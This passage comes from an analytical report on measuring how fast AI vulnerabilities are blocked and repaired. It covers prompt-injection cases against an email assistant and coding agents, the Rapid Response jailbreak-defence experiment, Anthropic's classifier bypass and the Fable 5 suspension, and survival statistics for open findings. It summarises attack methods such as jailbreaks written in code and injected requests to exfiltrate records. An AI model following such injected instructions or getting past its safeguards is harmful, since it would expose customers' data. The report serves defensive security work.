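The no-patch argument is weakest at this layer. The March finding was that a stranger could obtain customers' records, and the company prevented this without making its model any harder to fool. The assistant is now less useful, however, because it can no longer act on a customer's emailed request to send records to an accountant.

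Permissions can also fail. In some attacks Fogel described, the list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included everything the attack required. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent. Under Meta's stricter "rule of two", an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of these properties.

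A redesigned architecture takes some decisions away from the model. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, the model proposes an action and a separate program applies fixed rules to decide whether to carry it out. For the email assistant, a rule might allow records to be sent only to the address on the customer's file. No wording in a message could change that rule. The model could still write a false summary of the message, which no rule about sending would catch.

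SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reported in August 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or a similar design, and that companies had abandoned trials of agents too constrained to be useful. GitHub's answer to Guan also belongs at this layer. Copilot already filtered secrets out of the agent's environment, scanned its output for keys and restricted its network access, and Guan got past all three. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* says that GitHub's March 2026 security roadmap plans tighter limits on secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

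### What a company cannot repair in a rented model

The company with the email assistant rents its model from a supplier, which runs it on its own servers and keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The company can edit the system prompt, add a filter, cut permissions or redesign the application, but it cannot retrain the underlying model. Some suppliers let customers train an adapted copy, but the supplier still decides what the original can do and when to replace it.

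Customers who rent a model are also less able to test it than its developer is. OpenAI's attacking model learns from the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to outside users. Customers see only what the agent wrote and did, so they have to guess why an attack failed.

This helps explain why firms that sell applications are less likely than firms that make models to address AI flaws in their disclosure policies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* reports that 48% of model providers do so, against 17% of other AI vendors. The researchers suggest that application vendors may be receiving reports about models they do not control, and recommend that these vendors either forward the reports or state which models they use and where to report flaws in them.

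A company can close a ticket by forwarding the report to its model supplier, even though this repairs nothing. If it forwards a jailbreak after three days and marks the finding as done, the finding counts as three days in its average. If it keeps the finding open until the supplier releases a better model six months later, the finding counts as about 180 days, nearly all of them outside the company's control.

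### When a repair measured in percentages is finished

A repair that adds a parameterised query has a clear date, because the query is either in the code or not. Retraining might instead lower an attack's success rate in steps, from 40% to 8%, then to 2%, then to 0.6%. Suppose the supplier of the email assistant's model releases those three improvements on 1 June, 1 August and 1 November. Counted from discovery on 10 March, the time to fix is 83 days if "fixed" means a success rate below 10%, 144 days if it means below 3%, and 236 days if it means below 1%. A team that set its threshold after seeing the results could therefore choose which of these times to report.

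A low rate may still be too high. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who can send email for free can easily make 100 attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave one of its models that score for resisting instructions hidden in outside content. If the score meant that each independent attempt had a 2.87% chance of success, which is only one way to read it, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

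Showing that an attack rarely succeeds takes many attempts. At a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts produce at least one success about 95% of the time, so a tester who sees none in 300 can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of attempts, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. An assistant that passes 300 tests may still have a rate just under 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

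Luck also affects the date. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% is below a 1% threshold, yet it will get through 300 attempts without a failure only 22% of the time. If the team repeats the test every week until it sees a clean run, it will wait between four and five weeks on average, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A bad system can also pass if the test is repeated enough. At a true failure rate of 1%, the team has about an even chance of at least one clean run in 14 tries.

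Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the attacker sends the same text 100 times and the model rejects it for the same reason each time, the 100 attempts are closer to one, and 63% is too high. An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than calculated, and OpenAI built its attacking model to learn this way. SC Media's article cites a study in which human testers got past all 12 defences they tried.

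The 300 clean tests also cover only the kinds of attack that the tester used. Running more of them would narrow the estimate for known attacks, but an attacker might still find a new wording that works half the time, and no number of tests with older wordings would reveal it.

The defender can adapt as well. David C recommends logging the tools an LLM calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failed attempts leave traces. The 63% figure holds only if nobody reacts to the early failures. But if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 companies once each still has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one, and each company has at most one failure to notice.

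### The dispute over expected behaviour

Some vendors hold that certain abuses are inherent to product features and are not vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, which takes its title from Google's policy, is the most systematic study of this position among this report's sources on disclosure.

The researchers took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and found 168 with a disclosure policy or at least a security contact. Only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They sorted 422 passages from those policies by theme, and two people independently coded a sample of 100 to check that they agreed. They also compared archived versions of the policies to track changes up to August 2025.

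Vendors tended to accept a flaw when it broke a familiar security rule. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data through an AI system put it in scope. Policies accepted prompt injection ten times and excluded it four times. They accepted jailbreaking three times and excluded it eight times, and they accepted hallucination, in which a model states something false, once and excluded it six times. These numbers are small, and written policies don't determine what a vendor does in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities.

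The vendors' reasons for exclusion only partly support the no-patch view. Eight said the reports showed too little impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, and four that the risk was low. Only two said patching was impossible, including OpenAI, which wrote that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because complete mitigation may be infeasible.

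There is a reasonable case for excluding jailbreaks from bug bounties. A bounty pays for separate bugs that engineers can close, and a vendor that paid for every rewording of a jailbreak would face endless payments. A user who gets a chatbot to write a rude poem in their own session has not broken into anyone's account. Excluding a problem from a bounty also doesn't necessarily mean that the vendor ignores it, since Google runs a separate reward programme for abuse and OpenAI accepts reports through another channel.

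The researchers reply that the mechanism should not matter when the harm is familiar. If an attack leaks customers' data, the vendor should pay to fix it whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. They also read the statements from Google and OpenAI as an acknowledgement that vendors are selling products they can never fix, or at least not directly. They recommend that vendors at least track harmful outputs, even if they don't treat every one as a vulnerability, because discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. The 41% figure comes from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the share of visible harms.

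Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), a security researcher's announcement of more than 20 reports on AI agents, complains that some vendors seem unsure how to deal with prompt injection but keep adding risky capabilities. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the later conference paper on the same project, adds that vendors are shifting responsibility to users. Some vendors fixed their flaws within days, while others ignored reports for months. The fast fixes show that a flaw exploited through prompt injection can be patched in the application even if it can't be patched in the model.

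Classifying a report as expected behaviour also removes it from the repair-time statistics, because the vendor no longer has a finding to repair. A vendor could therefore shorten its average repair time by applying the label to its hardest cases.

### Bounties without advisories

Guan's three reports show how a vendor can close a ticket while much of the flaw remains. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and GitHub had all paid bounties but none had assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* repeated the claim.

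Guan's original disclosure confirms the payments of $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. The claim about missing advisories rests on Lyons's article, for which she interviewed Guan. None of the vendors answered her questions. Anthropic did add a warning to the agent's documentation that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted code changes. New users might read it, but Guan worries about existing users who have pinned their software to an older version and have no reason to reread the documentation. Vendors can issue identifiers for flaws of this kind. EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has one.

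Without advisories, outsiders have to reconstruct the dates from the researcher's account. Guan reported the Anthropic flaw in October 2025, and Anthropic rated it 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid him in November. Guan says the attack would still work in principle with a different command, so the apparent repair within weeks may be incomplete. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After he sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report, paid him and marked it resolved, but said it was still exploring ways to restrict the exposure.

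## The case for blocking attacks before repairing the flaw

A company can block an attack without knowing how to repair the flaw behind it. The email assistant's security team switched on a filter on 24 March, 37 days before the redesign was ready. People who favour blocking first would start by shortening the 14 days before the filter, when the attack still worked. Their view fits both explanations of why fixes take so long. If a fix is stuck in a queue, a filter can protect customers in the meantime. If nobody can fully repair the model, a company that rents it can still put a filter in front of it without the supplier's help.

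### What a day of delay costs

Imagine that an attacker sends the assistant one malicious email a day. The attack works half the time at first, 3% of the time once the filter is on, and never after the redesign. The expected number of successful attacks is

aP + b(F − P)

where a is the success rate before the block, b is the rate after it, P is the time to protection and F is the time to fix, both in days. For the March finding this gives 0.5 × 14 + 0.03 × 37, or about 8.1 successes, and 7 of them come before the filter. Taking 12 days off the time to protection would prevent 5.6 successes. Taking the same 12 days off the time to fix would prevent 0.4.

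More generally, blocking attacks a day sooner prevents a − b successful attacks, and fixing the flaw a day sooner prevents b. Faster blocking therefore prevents more when b is less than half of a, that is, when the block stops more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Many filters could do that on the day they go live.

The formula counts every successful attack equally, but a thief who copied all the customer records on day 3 gains little by copying them again on day 10. It also holds b constant for 37 days, although the attacker may find a way past the filter in that time.

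### The 24-hour survey

Sellers of runtime protection, which detects and blocks attacks on software while it runs, argue that fixes arrive too late to be the main defence. Their best-known recent evidence is a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 900 organisations, which concerns ordinary software. It found that only 9% remediate critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in production within 24 hours and another 74% take between one and seven days, according to SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*. Miggo Security, which sells runtime protection, sponsored the survey. Miggo's chief executive, Daniel Shechter, concludes that companies now have to "mitigate and protect, then patch".

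Shechter's reason is that a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. He told SC Media that one of his researchers used a newly released open-source patch to build a working attack within 60 minutes, with about $10 worth of an AI model's output. If that is typical, an organisation that installs patches within a week is exposed for several days. This applies less to a hosted AI model, because the supplier updates it for all customers at once.

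The survey supports the claim that fixes are slow, but it is weak evidence that slowness causes breaches. Of the organisations that missed the 24-hour mark, 80% reported incidents involving known vulnerabilities. However, nearly the whole sample missed it, and SC Media gives no incident rate for the 9% that met it. The answers are also self-reported and look optimistic beside Cobalt's median of 39 days for high-risk findings. These figures also don't show how quickly anyone deployed a block.

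Gidi Cohen, chief executive of Bonfy, another security vendor, points out that nearly half of the organisations with production incidents were compromised through vulnerabilities they had already identified. Those organisations knew what to block, so blocking it faster might have helped.

### How a team makes a block

A team first needs a working example of the attack. For the email assistant, the tester supplied one. Large AI companies also search for examples themselves. According to its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks that work across many questions about weapons of mass destruction, runs slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations, and hires firms to watch black markets. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that staff can study jailbreaks.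 Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this policy causes real problems with customers.

A filter built on one example may catch only that wording, so the team has a language model write hundreds of variations. For the assistant, the model might translate the request for the records into other languages or write it as if it came from the finance department.

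The team can then write a rule or train a classifier. A rule might look for certain patterns of text, and anyone can read it and see why it stopped a message. A classifier is a model, trained on the variations and on ordinary messages, that scores how much each new message resembles an attack. It may recognise wordings that no rule lists, but its mistakes are harder to explain.

Before deployment, the team runs harmless traffic through the filter, such as last month's customer email, and counts how many messages it wrongly blocks. If the filter is a classifier, the team also chooses the score above which it blocks a message. A lower cut-off stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages. After deployment, staff watch for attacks that get through and use each one as an example for the next update.

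Anthropic reported that it could create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but that deploying it could take days in some cases. Deployment can therefore delay a block much as it delays a fix, though usually for less time.

### The Rapid Response experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this process works when the defender has seen very few attacks. It argued that nobody had built a defence that resists every jailbreak, so developers should get better at responding to new ones. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which helped fund the study and later adopted the method.

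The researchers built a benchmark from six jailbreak strategies. They gave each defence a few successful attacks from each strategy, and only one in the hardest case. They then tested it on new attacks that used the same strategy and on others that used a changed version it had not been given. One strategy, for instance, was to write harmful requests in code, and its changed version used a different code. Each set of attacks drew on 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between the sets. The attacks targeted three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each behind a classifier that checked the user's input. A separate model judged whether an answer was harmful.

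All five defences used variations that a language model had written, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.

| Defence | How it blocks | Performance on changed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the input classifier further on the variations and on harmless requests | Best of the five |
| Regex | Filters out text patterns that a language model wrote and refined | Clearly worse than on attacks like those seen |
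| Embedding | Applies a simple statistical classifier to a numerical summary of each prompt | Clearly worse than on attacks like those seen |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the input classifier the five most similar known attacks | Held up better than regex and embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds protective text to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on attacks like those seen |

Fine-tuning the guard on one example per strategy cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for attacks like those seen and 93.6% for changed ones. If 500 in 1,000 attempts had worked before, about 2 would still work with the familiar strategy and about 32 with the changed one. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once with the familiar strategy and a 96% chance with the changed one.

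Much of the protection came from the generated variations. When the researchers trained the classifier on the observed attacks alone, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With the full set of variations, it fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variations also improved guard fine-tuning, though not consistently, and made little difference to the other defences.

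To measure how often the defences refuse harmless requests, Peng and colleagues ran them on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT whose makers had filtered out inappropriate content. All five defences refused more of these requests than the original system did. Guard fine-tuning had the smallest increase, partly because the researchers set its cut-off to preserve the original refusal rate. They also caution that the classifier had probably not seen WildChat before, so some of its good performance may come from learning what WildChat requests look like. A company with different users could see more wrongful refusals.

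The experiment is good evidence that observing one attack can be enough to block many similar ones. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers chose the attack variants in advance and nobody revised them after seeing the new defence. The researchers also assumed that developers can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, but developers can't start responding to an attack that nobody notices.

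### Response times at the laboratories

Anthropic at one time required itself to show, before releasing models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it would find and remediate jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep them from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the rule, which did not specify a number of days. In the same document, Anthropic said it aimed to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks" of a discovery, depending on the threat.

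In the safeguards report from the same month, Anthropic expected that it could often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but that an attack exposing a more basic weakness might take weeks or months to address. It had also repeated the Rapid Response method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming (attacks by people whom a company invites to break its defences). After staff trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of the prompts, the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the share of wrongly blocked questions in a set of difficult, harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that training on more examples of harmless biology would reduce this.

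Anthropic also forecast that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak of its weapons safeguards would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Outsiders could in principle check this forecast. If such a jailbreak appeared once a month, the company would have to block each one within about three to six days to meet it.

Nine months later, in its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no publicly available jailbreak of this kind since May 2025. But the jailbreaks it had learned of privately, through its bounty programme and outside testers, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had dealt with all but the most recent. The report doesn't give the number of days, so readers can't tell by how much the company missed its 10-day range. The admission is still some evidence that fixes were slow, since Anthropic had little to gain by making it.

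The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer has a separate requirement for rapid remediation. It commits the company to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers, bug bounties and red-teaming. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a strong case that safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. A case about sustained circumvention would presumably have to address response speed, but the policy doesn't require a figure. OpenAI gives no figure for its Atlas response loop either.

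### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A reported flaw in a safeguard led indirectly to the most disruptive response of 2026, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 for all users. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with classifiers meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model that got past the classifiers, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

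Anthropic disputes that the flaw was serious. It says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. In a statement on the day of the order, it said the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The bypass explains why the government acted, but the length of the suspension depended on law and negotiation as well as engineering.

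The suspension blocked the attack completely by blocking every customer. Anthropic trained a more selective replacement, a classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier stops a request, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users may still get an answer. Anthropic announced the classifier 18 days after the order. That interval doesn't measure time to protection, because Anthropic doesn't say when the Amazon researchers found the bypass or when the classifier was ready.

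Fable 5 also shows how a block can be in place before anyone finds an attack. Anthropic launched the model with a very broad biology classifier and spent several weeks rewriting its rules to allow more harmless uses. In the meantime, the classifier blocked ordinary questions from biologists. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

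After the suspension, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, and to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The promise of immediate mitigation applies only once staff have confirmed the severity, so it doesn't cover the time spent on triage. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published for discussion would let assessors raise a jailbreak's rating, and therefore its urgency, when no mitigation is likely in the near term.

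### Blocks against attackers who adapt

The main objection to blocking first is that attackers change their methods. A filter trained on March's attacks may fail in April, and a team that trusts it may have stopped looking for new attacks. Peng and colleagues noted that people had publicly broken some leading defences within hours of their release. Human testers also got past all 12 defences in the study that SC Media cited.

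Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get past an early version of its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It reports that 339 of them succeeded on the first question, but only four succeeded on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. The answers they obtained usually contained less detail than an unguarded model would give. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it later deployed may be easier to beat, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

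By January 2026 the defence had improved. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that Anthropic's method withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Testers still found narrower ones. The following month the UK's AI Security Institute developed a new attack, which CNAS presents as part of a move towards more powerful attacks on models whose internal workings are secret. In its June statement, Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but that someone probably would eventually.

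These results suggest that blocks can make broad attacks difficult while letting some narrow ones through. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one success can do. Anthropic assumes that an amateur trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over several weeks, so a bypass that works briefly or for one question is of limited use. It admits that this could be wrong, since someone might get a detailed plan in a single session. With the email assistant, one successful message is enough to send a customer's records to a stranger. By that standard, the important number from the public challenge is 339 rather than four. Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single output can cause substantial harm.

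Adaptation also changes the earlier arithmetic. If the attacker finds wordings that get past the filter 40% of the time, each further day without a fix results in 0.4 successful attacks, while putting the filter in place a day earlier would have prevented only 0.1. Blocking first is the better policy while the block works, and the team can tell whether it still works only by continuing to test it.

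Defenders can update their blocks too. Anthropic found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a block against a known jailbreak may also stop others that nobody has reported. But repeated updates can frustrate users, because each one may block a few more harmless requests. Cohen told SC Media that false positives lead security teams to "quietly turn enforcement off". Doing so removes the protection, even if the records still list the finding as mitigated.

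### Whether a block stops the clock

Sistany keeps mitigated findings open because a mitigation is "a decision to ship with the flaw present". Keeping the March finding open helps keep the redesign from being dropped. Once the known attack stops working, the product team has less reason to spend time on the repair, and if the ticket were marked as remediated, the redesign might never come up at another planning meeting.

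Used alone, though, the rule hides the work teams do to block attacks before fixing the flaw. Suppose two companies both fix a flaw in 51 days, but one also blocks the attack after a day. With one attack a day and the original success rates, the company with the block can expect 2 successful attacks and the other about 25. Sistany, who describes the rule as one defensible convention among several, would list the mitigated finding separately, but that count would not show how soon the company had blocked the attack.

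Reporting time to protection alongside time to fix solves most of this, provided that the protection clock restarts when an attack gets past the block. If a reworded message got past the filter on 5 April and the team blocked it on 9 April, the assistant would have been unprotected for 18 of the 51 days, but without a restart its time to protection would still be 14 days.

The repair date is harder to determine for Fable 5. The new classifier reduces the success rate of the technique in Amazon's report to below 1%, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques, and the underlying model can still do what the classifier forbids. If a team had set 1% as its threshold for a fix, a careful record would give the date the company blocked the reported technique and leave the repair date blank until tests with modified attacks also met that threshold.

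## The case against average repair time, and what to compute instead

Mean time to remediate covers only repaired findings, so a jailbreak that nobody fixes doesn't count toward the average, however long attackers can use it. Analysts who distrust the measure therefore want one that also counts unrepaired findings.

### How the average can move the wrong way

Suppose a company's testers report ten AI vulnerabilities in the first quarter. Six need only a changed setting, and the team fixes each in 10 days. The other four need a redesign and take 60 days each. The average repair time is (6 × 10 + 4 × 60) ÷ 10 = 30 days.

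In the second quarter the testers report the same mix, but the team is short of staff and fixes only the six easy findings. The average falls to 10 days while four serious flaws stay open. In the third quarter the testers report only six easy findings. The team fixes those in 10 days each and also finishes the redesigns for the four serious flaws, which by then have been open for 150 days. The average rises to (6 × 10 + 4 × 150) ÷ 10 = 66 days, although the company now has no open findings.

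A manager who watched only the average would praise the second quarter and worry about the third. The median repair time would not help, since it is 10 days in all three quarters.

Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), which covers tests from 2022 to early 2025, shows how repair time alone can mislead. Serious AI findings, those rated high or critical risk, had a repair time of 19 days, the shortest for any type of test. Ranking systems by that measure would have put AI applications first, even though clients had fixed only 21% of these findings, the lowest share for any type. Across all of Cobalt's tests, clients had fixed 69% of serious findings.

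Cobalt suggested that the 19 days reflected clients fixing the simpler problems. In Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*, Gunter Ollmann warns that fixing what is easy creates a false sense of security. This pattern may not be limited to AI. SecurityCareers.help's *Beyond the Scan*, an unofficial summary of Cobalt's wider 2025 report, describes hospitality companies as quick to fix serious findings (20 days) but among the least likely to fix them at all.

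### Why Cobalt's repair time for AI findings nearly doubled

A year later, both figures had gone up. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), a post by its research director Joe Brinkley, reports that clients had fixed 38.4% of high-risk AI findings and that the time to resolve them had risen from 19 days to 36. The share fixed was still the lowest for any type of system. For APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, it was 77.3%. Brinkley writes that two high-risk AI findings stay open for every one fixed, but his percentage gives a ratio of about 1.6, down from 3.8 the year before.

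Cobalt is inconsistent about whether these times are means or medians. The LLM report and Ollmann's post call the 19 days a mean, while Brinkley calls both figures medians. The LLM report uses the same test results as Cobalt's general report for that year, *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), which spells out MTTR as "median time to resolve". Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), the analysts' summary of those results, also gives medians. The 19 days is therefore probably a median mislabeled as a mean.

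The 36-day figure is less certain because it rests on Brinkley's description, and Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) expands MTTR as "mean time to resolution". A few very slow repairs usually pull a mean above the median. If the 19 days were a mean and the 36 a median, the true rise would probably be larger than it looks. If the 19 were a median and the 36 a mean, some of the rise could come from the change of measure.

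Brinkley says the longer time is a sign of progress. In his account, teams fixed only the easy findings in 2025, and in 2026 they began on flaws that require architectural changes, work with vendors or retraining of models. This would produce the pattern in the data, just as finishing four old redesigns raised the average in the third quarter above. The mix of findings partly supports him. Prompt injection made up 11.5% of the findings in Cobalt's AI tests in 2024, and Brinkley puts its frequency at 37.6% in the 2026 data. A rising share of fixed findings would be more impressive if testers were reporting more of a flaw that is hard to repair. But those percentages describe what testers found, not what clients fixed, and Cobalt may not have classified findings the same way in both years.

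The same figures could also have risen because clients had more time to fix older findings. The 2026 report covers five years of tests, so it probably includes many findings from the 2025 report, and clients had about another year to fix those.

Suppose testers report 100 findings on the same day. Clients fix 20 of them after 20 days, another 20 after 100 days, and the rest never. An analyst who counts on day 60 finds 20% fixed, in an average of 20 days. One who counts a year later finds 40% fixed, in an average of 60 days. Both figures have risen although nobody has changed how they work or which flaws they choose to fix.

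Cobalt's figures for all types of test suggest that the counting window matters. *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) gives the share of serious findings resolved as 69% overall but 55% by calendar year. That 14-point difference is nearly as large as the 17-point rise for AI. But the 2026 data include new AI findings that clients had little time to fix, and these would lower the share. If Cobalt tested many more AI systems in the last year, the average finding might be no older than before.

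Both explanations could be partly right, and Cobalt's published totals aren't enough to separate them. An analyst would need the discovery date, type of flaw, outcome and outcome date for every finding. She could then compare findings of the same age, for instance the share of 2024 findings that clients fixed within 180 days and the same share for 2025. She would also check whether year-old findings were closing faster than they used to.

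If the fix rates at each age had not changed, extra time alone could explain the rise. If they had gone up, and most of the additional fixes were redesigns or model changes, Brinkley would be right. But someone would have to rate each flaw's difficulty at discovery. A team that rates it afterwards will tend to call a flaw hard because it took a long time to fix, which makes "harder flaws take longer" true by definition.

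### A survival estimate for ten findings

Some findings have not yet reached the age at which an analyst wants to compare them. If a tester reports a finding 15 days before the end of the data and it is still open, the analyst knows only that its time to fix is more than 15 days. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and the standard solution is an estimator that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958.

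Consider ten findings and the first 90 days after each discovery:

- Four closed with a fix, on days 5, 10, 20 and 30.
- Two were open when the data ended, only 15 days after their discovery.
- Four were still open at day 90.

The average for the closed findings is (5 + 10 + 20 + 30) ÷ 4 = 16.25 days. The share still open at day 90 is harder to calculate because of the two young findings. Counting them as open gives 6 out of 10, or 60%, but assumes that nobody would have fixed either of them in the following 75 days. Leaving them out gives 4 out of 8, or 50%, but ignores that both stayed open for 15 days.

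The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each finding for as long as anyone observed it:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over every day tᵢ up to t on which a fix occurred

Here S(t) is the estimated share of findings still open after day t, nᵢ is the number open and under observation just before day tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number fixed on that day.

| Day | What happens | Open and observed just before | Multiply by | Estimated share still open |
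|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discovery | 10 | – | 100% |
| 5 | One fix | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | One fix | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 15 | Data end for two open findings | 8 | – | 80% |
| 20 | One fix | 6 | 5/6 | 66.7% |
| 30 | One fix | 5 | 4/5 | 53.3% |
| 90 | Data end for four open findings | 4 | – | 53.3% |

The estimate does not fall on day 15, because nobody fixed anything. Two findings leave the count that day, so the fix on day 20 is one out of six rather than one out of eight, and it lowers the estimate by more.

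You can check the answer with simple arithmetic. Of the six findings that were open and still under observation after day 15, four stayed open to day 90. The method assumes the two young findings would have stayed open at the same rate, so it counts two-thirds of each as open. That makes 4 + 1.33 = 5.33 findings out of 10, or 53.3%.

The half-life is the first day on which the estimate is 50% or less. Here the estimate is still above 50% on day 90, so the correct half-life to report is "more than 90 days", even though the same team could truthfully advertise an average repair time of 16.25 days.

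Some managers will still want a single number of days. They can use the mean time open with a cap at 90 days, which is the area under the estimated curve. For each stretch of days, multiply its length by the share still open:

| Days | Length | Share open | Length × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 5–10 | 5 | 0.900 | 4.50 |
| 10–20 | 10 | 0.800 | 8.00 |
| 20–30 | 10 | 0.667 | 6.67 |
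| 30–90 | 60 | 0.533 | 32.00 |
| **Total** | **90** | | **56.17** |

On average, then, a finding is open for an estimated 56.2 of its first 90 days. The cap is necessary because the data end at day 90, and a mean without one would require guessing how long the four unfixed findings will stay open.

Now suppose the team does better and fixes two of those four findings, on days 80 and 85. Four findings are open and observed just before day 80, so the share falls to 53.3% × 3/4 = 40%. Three are left just before day 85, so it then falls to 40% × 2/3 = 26.7%. The first 30 days still contribute 24.17 to the capped mean. The remaining 60 days add 50 × 0.533 + 5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.267 = 30, for a total of 54.2 days. The average for closed findings becomes (5 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 80 + 85) ÷ 6 = 38.3 days.

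| Measure | Four findings stay open | Two of them close on days 80 and 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, closed findings | 16.25 days | 38.3 days |
| Median time, closed findings | 15 days | 25 days |
| Estimated share open at day 90 | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| Half-life | More than 90 days | 80 days |
| Mean time open, capped at 90 days | 56.2 days | 54.2 days |

The average repair time for closed findings more than doubles because the team closed two more findings late. The capped mean improves by only two days, because those fixes came just 10 and 5 days before the 90-day cap. The share of findings still open halves. A company that wants credit for late fixes should report that share as well, or set a longer cap.

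Ten findings are far too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the 53.3% estimate is roughly 19% to 88%, using the usual approximation. A company with a dozen AI findings a year should publish the counts and dates along with any curve.

The method's main assumption is that censored findings would have closed at the same rate as others of their age, and more data would not remove it. If the two young findings came from a new agent whose flaws are harder to fix than those in the older chatbots, 53.3% would be too low. The assumption also fails if findings leave the records for a reason connected with repair. For example, a client who stops paying for tests may also have stopped fixing flaws.

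Cobalt's general data show how large the difference can be. In Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*, Wade Baker of the Cyentia Institute compares the two measures across all findings in the 2025 report, the great majority of them in ordinary software. The time to resolve was 67 days and the half-life was 3.2 years. For serious findings, the figures were 50 days and 104 days. Baker describes the 52% of findings that clients had not fixed as "never" resolved, but clients may still fix some of them.

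A half-life can be estimated even though clients had fixed only 48% of the findings. Many of the open findings were recent, and the survival estimate accounts for how long each one has been open, so a finding open for a month is not counted the same way as one open for three years. The estimated share fixed by a given age can therefore pass 50% even though the raw share has not.

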